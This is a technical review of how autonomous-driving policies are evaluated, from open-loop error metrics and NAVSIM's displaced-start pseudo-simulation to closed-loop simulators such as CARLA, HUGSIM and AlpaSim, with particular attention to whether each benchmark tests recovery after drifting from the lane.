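Because the car is always where the human drove it, a policy can score very well even if it can't return to its lane after drifting. Some of the best scores have come from planners that had no view of the road.

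### Distance from the human's path

The usual measure is the average displacement error, or ADE:

ADE = (1/N) × Σ ‖planned position − human's position‖

The sum runs over N future moments, often half a second apart. Some researchers call the same distance the L2 error.

KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) illustrates the main problem using the example of a human driving at 100 km/h. One policy plans to stay in the lane but slow to 70 km/h, a drop of 8.33 m/s. With points every half-second for four seconds, the average point lies 2.25 seconds ahead, so the ADE is 8.33 × 2.25, or 18.75 m. Another policy keeps the human's speed but swerves 1.8 m to the right, off the road, and its ADE is only 0.90 m, about a twentieth of the safe plan's.

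A better scoring formula could fix that, but it would still test the policy only on the human's path and with the human's recent motion as input. Under those conditions, neither an inability to correct drift nor the copycat problem lowers the score much.

### Prediction error and driving in CARLA

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well a model's prediction error predicts its driving performance. They trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, while an expert program handled the throttle and brake. They then tested each model on 25 drives in a new town and compared its success rate with its error on recorded driving.

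Among the half of the models with the lowest errors, the correlation between squared steering error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The error therefore accounts for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared). Two models had similar errors, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

The correlation rose when the test data included views outside the expert's normal one. It reached 0.54 with recordings that included deliberate steering disturbances, and 0.77 when views from two side cameras, turned 30 degrees left and right, were added. Codevilla and colleagues concluded that test data should include recoveries from perturbations.

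Changing the formula also helped. Counting only whether the model chose left, right or straight on gave 0.65 with ordinary recordings. Adding up errors over several steps, which was meant to catch a steady bias like the half-degree heading error, did no better than simple absolute error, possibly because the sum shows where the errors would push the car but not whether the policy would then steer back.

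The more successful formulas did worse in a harder test. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of one imitation model on 36 longer CARLA routes. The left-right-straight measure correlated at only 0.22 with the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions. A measure that gave more weight to errors on frames where the model's predictions were uncertain reached 0.69.

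Aich and colleagues measured that uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and seeing how much its output changed. They had also randomly switched off parts to create some of the weaker variants. They describe the two uses as independent, but the overlap may still have strengthened the correlation.

### Better forecasts, worse driving

In nuPlan, planners that score higher on one kind of test can even score lower on the other. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared planners on 1,118 scenarios in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. The open-loop score measures errors in position and heading up to eight seconds ahead. The closed-loop score comes from 15-second simulated drives and penalises collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

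| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic | Closed-loop score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Network given only the lane's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Network given the map and traffic | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Network not given the car's own motion | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules that compare 15 possible paths | 42 | 93 | 92 |
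| IDM | Rules for following a lane and the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |

In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human and stayed on the road, so it scored badly in open loop and well in closed loop. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, but once it was driving, it extended its own errors and eventually left the road.

Copying can also raise a policy's open-loop score while making it drive worse. When PDM-Open had no centre line, giving it two seconds of past motion raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score in replayed traffic from 50 to 34. A developer choosing between the two versions by prediction error would have kept the one that drove much worse.

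The results may exaggerate the advantage of rules over networks, because PDM-Closed chooses its paths with a formula that closely resembles the closed-loop score. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark paper, adds that the reacting traffic follows a rule much like IDM's, which may favour IDM.

Neither objection applies to the team's hybrid planner, which follows PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds and has a network adjust only the later points. The simulator's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the car drives as it does with PDM-Closed. The closed-loop scores stayed at 92 and 93, while the open-loop score rose from 42 to 84.

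### A planner with no view of the road

Researchers have often tested camera-based planners on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) matched the scores of such planners with a small network that received no camera or laser data, only information such as the car's speed and past path.

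*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also removed the past path, giving its network, Ego-MLP, only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command. Ego-MLP's average error over three seconds was 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD, two well-known camera-based planners. One reason for the low error is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right.

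Ego-MLP has no information about where its lane is, so it can't correct a drift except by luck. It can still match the leading systems' scores, which is the clearest evidence that the score doesn't measure recovery. The half-degree car would also score well, because if its plan were otherwise perfect, it would be 0.52 m off after three seconds, less than the three-second error of any planner in the comparison.

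Li and colleagues then blanked out VAD's camera images. The system could no longer detect anything, but its average planning error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they instead set its speed input to zero, the error rose to 6.16 m, so VAD's plans depended far more on the car's own motion than on the camera images.

The team also counted how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road. Ego-MLP's paths did so in 2.93% of cases and UniAD's in 1.59%, although UniAD had the larger average error. Training another planner to also map the road cut its crossings from 3.71% to 2.60%, but raised its average error from 0.52 m to 0.96 m. Scoring by distance alone would therefore have ranked the retrained planner lower, even though more of its plans stayed on the road.

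### One plan, simulated for four seconds

The benchmark described in *NAVSIM* (2024) replaces distance from the human with a short simulation. The policy sees one recorded moment and commits to a four-second plan. A standard controller then follows the plan in a simplified top-down model of the scene, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The first version's score, the PDM Score, is:

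PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

The whole score is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user (NC = 0) or leaves the drivable area (DAC = 0). Hitting a static object halves NC. EP measures progress, TTC the safety margin to other vehicles, and C comfort. In KE:SAI's example, a simplified version of this score gives the slower plan 0.70 and the swerve 0.

The benchmark also removes easy scenes. In the unfiltered recordings, holding a constant speed and heading scores 79%, compared with 91% for the human driver. After filtering, the scores are 22% and 95%, so a policy can no longer score well just by keeping its speed and heading constant.

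But each test begins on the human's path, and the policy makes only one decision. After four seconds, the car heading half a degree off is 0.7 m from the centre of the lane. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the lane is 3.5 m wide, the car is still fully inside it. On an empty road it would get nearly full marks, and the test would end six seconds before the car's centre reached the lane line. *BLUE* (2026), which uses NAVSIM alongside CARLA tests, also warns that NAVSIM doesn't model compounding errors.

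NAVSIM's first version is also becoming less able to distinguish the best systems. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.6 for a camera-based planner, almost equal to the human's 95. The second version adds tests in which the car starts away from the human driver's recorded position.

### Eight models on two benchmarks

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, published in May 2026 by a team at Bosch, compared NAVSIM scores with driving scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The team collected published results for 15 models, but only eight had both a first-version NAVSIM score and a Bench2Drive score.

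| Model | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.90. Of the 28 pairs of models, 25 were in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the strongest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, followed by staying on the road at 0.71 and the safety margin at 0.59. The correlation for avoiding collisions was only 0.45, probably because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

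Distance from the human's path was a much worse predictor of driving score. For a different set of seven models, the Bosch team reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance (L2 error) and driving score, but the values in its table give about −0.14. With so few models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

The 0.90 correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only eight models. A standard approximation gives a range of about 0.5 to 0.98 for the true correlation. Most of the driving scores come from single runs, and repeating a run can change a score by about five points. All three reversals occurred among the five models with the highest NAVSIM scores, where the rank correlation is only 0.6. NAVSIM therefore seems better at separating weak models from strong ones than at ranking the strong ones.

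The largest reversal was SafeDrive's drop from third place to fifth. The Bosch team blames its cautious driving, which Bench2Drive can penalise as too slow. That explanation is doubtful because, according to the study, the protocol behind these scores reports slow driving separately. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt also overtook SafeDrive despite making less progress on NAVSIM. Poor recovery could cause such a drop, but so could other weaknesses, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which did.

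### Using the score anyway

A good NAVSIM score is evidence that a policy usually makes a sensible plan for the next few seconds when it starts where a human driver would be. This is somewhat relevant to drift, because a policy that plans badly from mid-lane will leave the lane more often. The score is also a reasonable way to discard weak models before running full simulations. Prediction error is most useful for comparing versions of one model, as in Waymo's scaling study, where lower loss correlated with fewer failures.

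Recorded drives can also show that a policy is unlikely to recover. A developer can blank the camera images, as Li and colleagues did, or set the motion history to zero, as the AutoE2E group did. If the plan hardly changes without the images, the policy is probably not steering by the road and may not detect that it has drifted. If the plan does change, the result is less informative, because the policy may be using the images only to brake for other vehicles. If the recording car had side cameras, a developer can easily use their views to test how the policy steers from off the human path.

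## Testing recovery by starting the car off the path

Running a policy on a side-camera image shows how it would first steer from one displaced position, but not whether the car would get back to its lane. A more direct test is to start the car off the path, let the policy drive and check whether the car returns. Bansal and colleagues tested ChauffeurNet this way from 20 displaced starts. The result depends on how far off the path the car starts, how long it has to return and what counts as a return.

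### A protocol that still has to be run

In September 2026, Kieto proposed a simple version for CARLA. The car starts 1, 2 or 3 m left or right of the lane centre, either parallel to the lane or turned 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, which gives 30 combinations. It counts as recovered if, within five seconds and without a collision, it gets within 0.5 m of the lane centre and 5 degrees of the lane's direction, and stays there for one second. Kieto would report the recovery rate and the time taken for each combination, which would show the offsets and angles at which the car starts failing to recover.

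The one-second rule catches some false recoveries. The weaving car in the DAgger example, which steered on offset alone, would start a metre from the centre and swing back and forth across the lane. It would fail because it would be within half a metre of the centre for only about 0.8 seconds on each pass. But it would pass if each full swing took more than six seconds instead of 4.7, so requiring the car to stay near the centre for longer would be safer.

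Testing from both sides of the path also matters, because a policy can recover from one side but not the other. With the fading correction from the half-degree example, a car that starts a metre to the right is within half a metre of the centre after about 1.8 seconds because its heading error carries it inward, but a car that starts a metre to the left never returns.

The hardest starts leave little room for error. At 18 mph, the speed in Kieto's training data, a car pointing 30 degrees outward moves sideways at 4 m/s. If it starts 3 m out and can change its sideways speed by 3 m/s every second, it moves another 2.7 m outward before turning back. Even with perfect steering, it needs about four of the five seconds to recover. The smallest starting heading error is 15 degrees, but Gao and colleagues found that 4 degrees was enough to make current models fail turns.

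Starting the car off the path might also make the route input to Kieto's own policy describe the wrong lane, because that input begins at the lane point nearest the car. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, a car displaced 2 or 3 m towards the neighbouring lane is closer to that lane's centre than to its own.

Kieto has not run the protocol. The recoveries described in the report, including some from off the road, were observed informally, with no count of the times the policy failed to return.

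The simulator also drew route markers on the road, which were visible in the camera images and, like the lane-centre points, may have helped the policy return. Kieto proposes removing these aids one at a time, and comparing policies trained with no displaced starts, with the current small displacements, and with explicit recovery routes.

### Near-crash starts with a real car

A team at MIT had already run a test of this kind on a real road. Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, describe VISTA, a simulator that turns recorded camera images into views from nearby positions. It can shift the car by up to 1.5 m and rotate it by up to 15 degrees. The team trained a steering policy in VISTA by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for every step until it left its lane. (The later *VISTA 2.0*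 (2021) is an open-source version that simulates several types of sensor.)

The team road-tested the policy in a Toyota Prius at a constant 20 km/h on rural roads not used in training. They started the car with a large sideways or heading offset and repeated each start at 15 locations. The car had five seconds to return to the centre of its lane.

On average, the VISTA policy recovered more than twice as often as the next best policy. The runner-up was a strong baseline because it was trained to imitate real driving using shifted views and corrective steering, much like NVIDIA's 2016 system. For sideways offsets alone, the VISTA policy's advantage was only about 30%, so its lead must have come mainly from heading errors, which were harder for every policy.

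The VISTA result is more direct evidence than the Waymo and RAD collision results that rewards can teach a car to return to its lane. But rewards may not be the reason the VISTA policy recovered better than the clone, because it also practised from positions its own driving had produced and the clone did not.

The low speed also limits the result. At 20 km/h, a car pointing 15 degrees away from its lane moves sideways at 1.4 m/s. At 72 km/h, it would move sideways at 5.2 m/s and leave the lane in about a third of a second. The recovery criterion also did not require the car to stay in the lane centre after reaching it.

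### Two short plans in place of a drive

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduces the test that is the basis of NAVSIM v2. The original NAVSIM benchmark scores one four-second plan that starts from the human driver's position. Pseudo-simulation adds a second set of plans that start from displaced positions, using images prepared in advance. It requires no real car or continuous simulated drive.

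The first stage works like the original NAVSIM test, except that other vehicles react to the car by following a simple car-following rule. The software also records where the car ends up.

The second stage repeats this from about a dozen other starting positions per scene, prepared as follows:

1. The software lays a grid around the place the human driver reached after four seconds. Positions are 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m on each side, and 5 m apart along the road, over the range the car could reach by braking or accelerating.
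2. For each position, it finds a similar human trajectory and takes the car's heading and recent motion from it. It rejects trajectories that differ from the recorded driver's by more than 1 m/s in speed, 1 m/s² in acceleration or 20 degrees in heading.
3. It removes starts where the car would be in a collision, off the drivable area, on the wrong side of the road or running a red light. If fewer than five starts remain, it drops the scene.
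4. A neural reconstruction of the scene supplies the camera images.

Placing these off-path starts four seconds later gives the traffic time to react to the displaced car and the policy a plausible motion history. Preparing a scene takes one to two hours, but every policy can then use the same images. A policy makes about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in an eight-second nuPlan drive.

Both stages use the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS:

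EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

NC, DAC, EP and TTC carry over from the first version's score. The new terms are DDC for driving in the right direction, TLC for obeying traffic lights and LK for lane keeping. Two measures of comfort (HC and EC) replace the previous one. A zero on any of the four multiplied terms makes the whole score zero. A violation doesn't count if the human driver committed it in the same scene, which avoids penalising a justified swerve round an obstacle but may also leave real mistakes unpenalised.

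### How the starts count

The second-stage score is a weighted average that favours starts near the end of the first plan:

combined score = s₁ × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here s₁ is the first-stage score, sᵢ is the score from start i, and dᵢ is the distance between that start and the place where the first plan ended. The variance σ² determines how quickly the weights fall with distance, and the benchmark sets it to 0.1 m².

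Suppose a policy scores 0.9 in the first stage, and the scene has three displaced starts:

| Distance from the first plan's end | Weight | Share of the total weight | Score from this start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.819 | 73.6% | 1 |
| 0.5 m | 0.287 | 25.8% | 0.4 |
| 1.0 m | 0.007 | 0.6% | 0 |

The weighted average is 0.839, so the combined score is 0.9 × 0.839, or about 0.76. A plain average of the three starts would have given 0.42. Although the policy failed completely when it started a metre off the path, removing that start would raise the combined score by only 0.005.

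The weights are sensibly designed to avoid penalising a policy for failing in places it would probably never reach. They also adapt to the policy's mistakes. If its first plan ends a metre off course, starts around that point get the most weight. This makes the test closer to on-policy evaluation than a fixed set of offsets would.

The half-degree car shows how much the result depends on the road. Suppose it never corrects its drift on an empty road with lanes on both sides going the same way. Its first plan ends 0.7 m left of centre, which loses it no points. From the nearest displaced starts, 0.5 m and 1 m to the left, it drifts further out and loses only its lane-keeping points. Lane keeping counts for only 2 of the 16 points in the average, so the car still scores about 0.88.

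On a single 3.5 m lane with no shoulder, the same car scores about 0.10. It can't start a metre out, because a car 1.8 m wide would already be over the edge. From half a metre out, it leaves the road after two seconds and scores zero. The benchmark therefore penalises a failure to correct heavily if the car leaves the road within four seconds, but only lightly otherwise.

According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the released scorer weights all the starts equally if every weight rounds to zero, and it averages the combined scores of two successive frames in each scene.

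### Agreement with simulated drives

To check the method, Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned, in both pseudo-simulation and eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan. Pseudo-simulation scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), compared with about 70% for the best single-stage test. Adding the second stage therefore accounted for roughly a third of the variation that the single-stage test missed.

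This supports using the score to predict how well a planner will do in nuPlan. It is weaker evidence about recovery. The comparison left out lane keeping, traffic lights and one of the comfort measures because nuPlan's closed-loop tests don't support them. It also didn't cover the rendered views, because the planners read true positions and maps instead of camera images. Eight seconds is also short for a slow drift. The half-degree car would be 1.4 m off course by then, with its centre still in the lane.

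The choice of weights reflects the same goal. Cao and colleagues tried several variances and found that small ones, 0.05 and 0.1, gave the best agreement with the closed-loop scores. This would be expected if most planners stay near their planned path in ordinary drives, because failures from further out would then rarely affect the result. A setting that predicts average driving well can therefore give almost no weight to the larger departures that a recovery test should examine. The 0.8 agreement may also be slightly optimistic, because the settings were chosen on the same planners used to measure it.

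With only about three displaced starts per scene, the correlation stayed above 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the full set. The test can therefore be run with little compute, but a high correlation doesn't require wide coverage of off-path positions.

### Separating the pictures from the displacement

A policy might do badly in the second stage because the images look artificial, not because the car is out of place. Cao and colleagues checked this with LTF, a camera-based planner trained only on real images:

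| Images | Car's position | Driving score | Accuracy of LTF's map of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Recorded | 62.3 | 46.0 |
| Rendered | Recorded | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Rendered | Displaced | 44.2 | 36.9 |

The last column shows the overlap between LTF's map of the road, pavement and vehicles and the true one. Rendering noticeably reduced this overlap but lowered the driving score by only 1.3 points. Displacing the car then lowered the score by another 16.8 points, although the overlap hardly changed. For this planner, most of the drop therefore seems to come from the displaced starts rather than the rendering.

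The check covers only one planner. Rendering is also easiest from the recorded positions, because the reconstruction was trained on real images taken there. The small further change in the map suggests that the displaced views were not much worse, but an average could hide faults in a few important places, such as a blurred kerb.

PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that is given true positions, also left the drivable area more often from displaced starts. Its score for staying on the road fell 8.2 points, from 98.8 to 90.6, while LTF's fell 9.3. Some starts are evidently hard even for a planner with perfect perception.

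### The leaderboard in March 2026

The public leaderboard uses navhard, which contains 450 recorded starting frames and 5,462 displaced ones. In March 2026, PDM-Closed led with a combined score of 56.6. The other planners scored as follows, with recorded positions before the slash and displaced positions after it:

| Planner | Combined score | Staying on the road | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
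| DrivoR | 54.5 | 98.2 / 91.6 | 94.8 / 56.0 |
| SimScale | 53.2 | 99.1 / 94.2 | 95.7 / 60.0 |
| GuideFlow | 51.5 | 98.0 / 89.5 | 94.8 / 52.5 |
| ZTRS | 48.1 | 97.5 / 90.4 | 96.2 / 60.4 |
| RAP | 39.6 | 94.4 / 83.8 | 94.6 / 52.2 |
| NavFormer | 34.1 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 94.7 / 48.2 |
| LTFv6 | 31.9 | 86.6 / 75.5 | 94.4 / 50.0 |
| LTF | 25.1 | 79.5 / 70.2 | 94.2 / 45.4 |
| Network without camera images | 14.1 | 55.7 / 51.9 | 83.5 / 40.8 |
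| Constant velocity | 11.4 | 42.8 / 59.1 | 78.6 / 47.9 |

DrivoR, the planner from *Driving on Registers*, generates several paths, scores them and picks one. It came first among the planners without access to true positions, but SimScale, which was trained on perturbed drives, stayed on the road more often from displaced starts. This is some evidence that training with perturbations helps recovery, though SimScale's training displacements cover the same 2 m range as the test's.

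The top planners' scores are close. If scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible when many are close to 0 or 1, the average over 450 independent scenes has a standard error of about two points. This is larger than the difference between DrivoR and SimScale. Comparing planners scene by scene would reduce the uncertainty. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) does this for its own variants and reports 95% intervals.

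More recent results come mostly from developers' own papers. Cao and colleagues advise against relying on self-reported scores because even a different version of a software library can change them. *VITAL* (2026) reports that its planner, trained for the first version of NAVSIM, scored 82.3 when starting from recorded positions and 47.1 from displaced ones. Further training raised the first score to 83.3 but lowered the second to 46.2, so the combined score hardly changed.

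Training DriveZero's student on displaced scenes raised its score by more than 20 points when it started from displaced positions, but left its score about the same when it started from recorded ones. A developer who looked only at the first stage, which uses recorded positions, would miss that improvement.

### Why lane-keeping scores fall so far

The largest drops in the leaderboard are in lane keeping, where every camera-based planner's score falls from about 95 to between 45 and 60. Part of this drop comes from where the car starts, so the scores don't mean that the planners fail to return to their lanes about half the time.

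According to NAVSIM's *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, the measure penalises driving too far from the lane centre for too long, and does not apply at junctions. The Autoware Foundation's version of the score sets the limits at 0.5 m and two seconds. Six of the nine sideways positions in the starting grid are more than 0.5 m from where the human was. If the human was in mid-lane, a car starting at any of those six is already beyond the 0.5 m limit and has two seconds to get back within it.

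At normal road speeds, a car can often return in time. One that starts 2 m out and parallel to the lane can get within half a metre in two seconds with an initial sideways acceleration of about 1.4 m/s². At 3 m/s, about 11 km/h, it would have to turn almost as tightly as it can. But a sound, steady return can fail if it is too gentle. With the correction rate of 0.5 per second from the half-degree example and no heading error, a car that starts 1 m out gets within half a metre after 1.4 seconds and passes. It takes 2.2 seconds from 1.5 m and 2.8 seconds from 2 m, so it fails both times.

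The constant-velocity planner never steers back to a lane, yet it scored 47.9 from displaced starts, more than LTF and almost the same as NavFormer. The comparison is rough because the planners' first plans end in different places and so favour different starts. Still, it suggests that a score near 50 shows little ability to recover, and that the leaders' 60 is a modest improvement on a planner that doesn't steer back at all.

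Lane keeping also explains only part of the fall in the overall score. LTF's lane-keeping score dropped by 48.8 points when the car was displaced, but lane keeping has a weight of 2 in 16, so this drop can lower the overall score by at most 6.1 points. The overall score fell by 16.8, so most of the loss must have come from other failures. LTF's score for avoiding collisions fell from 96.2 to 77.7, and its score for driving in the right direction fell from 99.1 to 84.2. These two drops are better evidence that LTF drives poorly off the path, because the benchmark removes starts in which the car is already colliding or on the wrong side of the road.

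A simpler measure would distinguish a slow return from a failed one. The scorer could report the car's distance from the lane centre at the start and end of each plan, and whether the car was still moving toward the centre.

### How far the displaced starts reach

The benchmark starts the car only mildly off the human's path. No start is more than 2 m to the side of the human's position, and the filters remove many of the outer starts on narrow roads. In the single 3.5 m lane, only three of the nine sideways positions remain. The car can't start with two wheels on the verge, so the benchmark could not test the recoveries from off the road that Kieto observed, or start from the positions AutoE2E's model reached when it left the road.

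Removing these starts can even make the second stage easier. The constant-velocity planner stayed on the drivable area in 42.8% of cases from recorded positions and 59.1% from displaced ones. It was no better at steering in the second stage, so the difference must come from which starts remained and how they were weighted.

The weights narrow the range further. If a first plan ends exactly on a mid-lane grid position and no neighbouring start is missing, that position gets 63% of the weight, the two positions half a metre to either side share 36%, and those a metre or more away share less than 1%. For a policy that plans well from the human's path, the combined score therefore mostly tests whether it can handle being half a metre out of place.

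The motion history comes from human trajectories, so it can show a car that has moved sideways over the last few seconds. A policy that copies its own motion may continue in that direction, so the second stage can partly expose the copycat problem. But like other perturbations chosen in advance, the history won't include the odd sequences of errors a failing policy can produce, unless a human once drove that way.

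Finally, in pseudo-simulation the policy plans only once from each displaced start, and the controller follows that plan to the end. Suppose that whenever the car is a metre from the lane centre, the policy plans to drive straight for half a second and then return smoothly over the next two seconds. In pseudo-simulation, the car is within half a metre of the centre after 1.5 seconds and gets the full lane-keeping score. On the road, the policy would make a new plan every tenth of a second, and each plan would begin with half a second of driving straight, so the car would never start to return.

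## Testing recovery in full closed-loop simulation and on the road

Pseudo-simulation can miss a policy that keeps postponing its return to the lane, because the test follows one plan to the end. A full closed-loop test reveals this failure within seconds, because the car does not return.

Researchers now run closed-loop tests on hundreds of simulated scenes rebuilt from real streets. But most published scores count crashes and road departures, and some simulators end the drive just when a large recovery would have to begin. A good total score is therefore only weak evidence that a car can recover after drifting off the human path.

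### One cycle of the loop

A camera-based closed-loop simulator repeats the same steps until the drive ends:

1. It renders what the cameras would see from the car's present position.
2. The policy receives the images, usually with the speed and route, and plans a path.
3. A controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.
4. A model of the vehicle moves the car, and the other road users move too.
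5. The simulator renders new images from the new position.

A 20-second drive at ten cycles a second has 200 cycles. The car that is half a degree off course moves only 1.7 cm sideways in each cycle, which would hardly affect the score of a single plan. But each cycle starts where the last one ended, so after 200 cycles the car is 3.5 m off its path. With a correction rate of 0.5 per second, the same car would settle at about 35 cm. The test therefore separates a policy that corrects its drift from one that doesn't, even though the two score almost the same on recorded driving.

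### Four simulators compared

| Platform | What the policy sees | Other traffic | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Positions and a map, no images | Replays the recording or follows a simple rule | Weighted score for safety, progress and comfort |
| CARLA with Bench2Drive | An artificial world drawn by a game engine | Reacts to the car | Driving score and success rate |
| HUGSIM | Neural reconstructions of real streets | Includes oncoming and cutting-in vehicles | HD-Score |
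| AlpaSim | Neural reconstructions of real streets | Replays the recording in the tests described here | Distance between events, or a score from 0 to 1 per scene |

Bench2Drive is a set of routes and traffic situations in CARLA. *DriveE2E* (2025) also uses CARLA but places traffic recorded by roadside sensors in digital copies of the junctions where it was recorded.

nuPlan comes closest to measuring drift directly. According to *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning* (2023), a review, its measures of similarity to human driving include the error in sideways position. Its off-road rule, as *CCIL* (2023) describes it, allows a corner of the car to be up to 0.3 m outside the drivable area.

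HUGSIM's HD-Score rates safety and comfort at each moment, averages the ratings over the drive and multiplies the result by the share of the route completed. A car that briefly leaves the road and returns can therefore lose less of its score than one that stays off it. The separate ratings can be misleading on their own. The shipped openpilot model had the best collision rating of the seven systems Gao and colleagues compared on HUGSIM, 0.819, largely because it often stalled and completed only 22% of the route on average.

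### The 2026 AlpaSim challenge

NVIDIA, KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong organised a public competition in AlpaSim in 2026, with one track using NVIDIA's Physical AI AV recordings (PAI-AV) and the other using nuPlan's. KE:SAI says that policies had to fit within 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim for ten plans a second, and that the organisers tested them on thousands of private scenes. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) allowed each team three official submissions a month.

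The PAI-AV track scores drives as Gao and colleagues did in their own tests, with zero for a serious failure such as straying 4 m from the route corridor. Otherwise the score is

score = min(p / 0.8, 1)

where p is the car's progress relative to the human's. A car that covers 80% of the human's distance without a serious failure gets full marks, wherever it was in its lane.

The leaderboard combines these scores using item response theory rather than a simple average. This method, taken from educational testing, estimates each policy's ability together with each scene's difficulty. KE:SAI points out that an average depends on the mix of tasks and can hide a weakness in one skill. However, a single ability estimate can also hide a weakness in recovery.

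Lao Siji, the openpilot adaptation trained on its own mistakes, ranks third on the PAI-AV leaderboard with an ability score of 2,497, according to its developers. This ranking may not have been final, because the rules gave at least the top three teams an extra run. The organisers aimed to decide the PAI-AV winners by 15 November and the nuPlan winners by 23 November.

Scoring departures correctly also proved difficult in the competition. The scorer had wrongly recorded cars as leaving the route corridor, and the organisers published corrected leaderboards on 22 October. An earlier version of the scorer had not checked for road departures on the nuPlan track. Another early version could record violations in some scenes even when a car followed the human's path exactly.

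### The same policies in three simulators

Gao and colleagues also ran several policies on 433 local AlpaSim scenes, on HUGSIM and on Odyssey, another simulator built from reconstructed streets. The middle columns show how many AlpaSim drives ended in failure.

| Policy | AlpaSim score | Left the road or route | Hit something in front | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.119 | 236 | 65 | 0.327 | 4.6 |
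| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 189 | 50 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 140 | 55 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 127 | 36 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.774 | 29 | 31 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 16 | 15 | 0.460 | 49.4 |

The first four policies had not trained in AlpaSim, and each left the road or route at least 2.5 times as often as it hit something in front. The last two had trained there, and they failed in these two ways about equally often. This fits the view that closed-loop training mainly improves steering, although a policy can also leave the route by taking a wrong turn.

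Recovery results depend partly on the simulator. WA-JEPA failed 245 of the 433 AlpaSim scenes but tied with Lao Siji on HUGSIM. Gao and colleagues say that the first four policies' AlpaSim scores reflect the difference between the simulator and the policies' training data as much as the planners themselves. *DriveArena* (2024) reports more generally that systems trained on recorded data do not transfer directly to simulators.

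### What a score of 1.50 means

Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model with 34 billion parameters, has an AlpaSim score of 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 reconstructed scenes, according to the AI-generated summary of a post by NVIDIA. The challenge uses a different scale, on which no drive can score more than 1.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) tests several models in AlpaSim and defines the score as the average distance travelled between events, which are close encounters with other road users and departures from the road. One version counts every event, and the other counts only those the car caused.

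The paper's results show that the unit must be kilometres. Alpamayo-R1, an earlier NVIDIA model, caused a close encounter in 6% of drives and left the road in 17%, or about 0.23 events per drive. Its score was 0.58 units per event, so the average drive covered 0.23 × 0.58, or 0.13 units. The car completed 67% of the route on average, which makes a full scene about 0.2 units long. The same calculation also gives about 0.2 for the other three models where it is possible. In kilometres, that is 200 m in 20 seconds, or an average of 36 km/h, whereas in metres each scene would be only 20 cm long.

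A score of 1.50 therefore means one event every 1.5 km. If all 913 scenes are about 200 m long and the car completes them, it covers about 183 km and has roughly 120 events. Chance variation in a count of 120 is about 9%, which would give the score an uncertainty of 0.14, close to the ±0.13 in the summary.

One event every 1.5 km would be alarming on an ordinary drive, though difficult scenes would raise the rate. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) reports a worse result for the same model on 913 AlpaSim scenes. The model caused a collision in 8.4% of them, left the road in 14.7% and completed 71% of the route on average. At 200 m per scene, that is about one event every 0.6 km. The two tests may have defined events differently or given the model different inputs, so scores from separate studies can't safely be compared.

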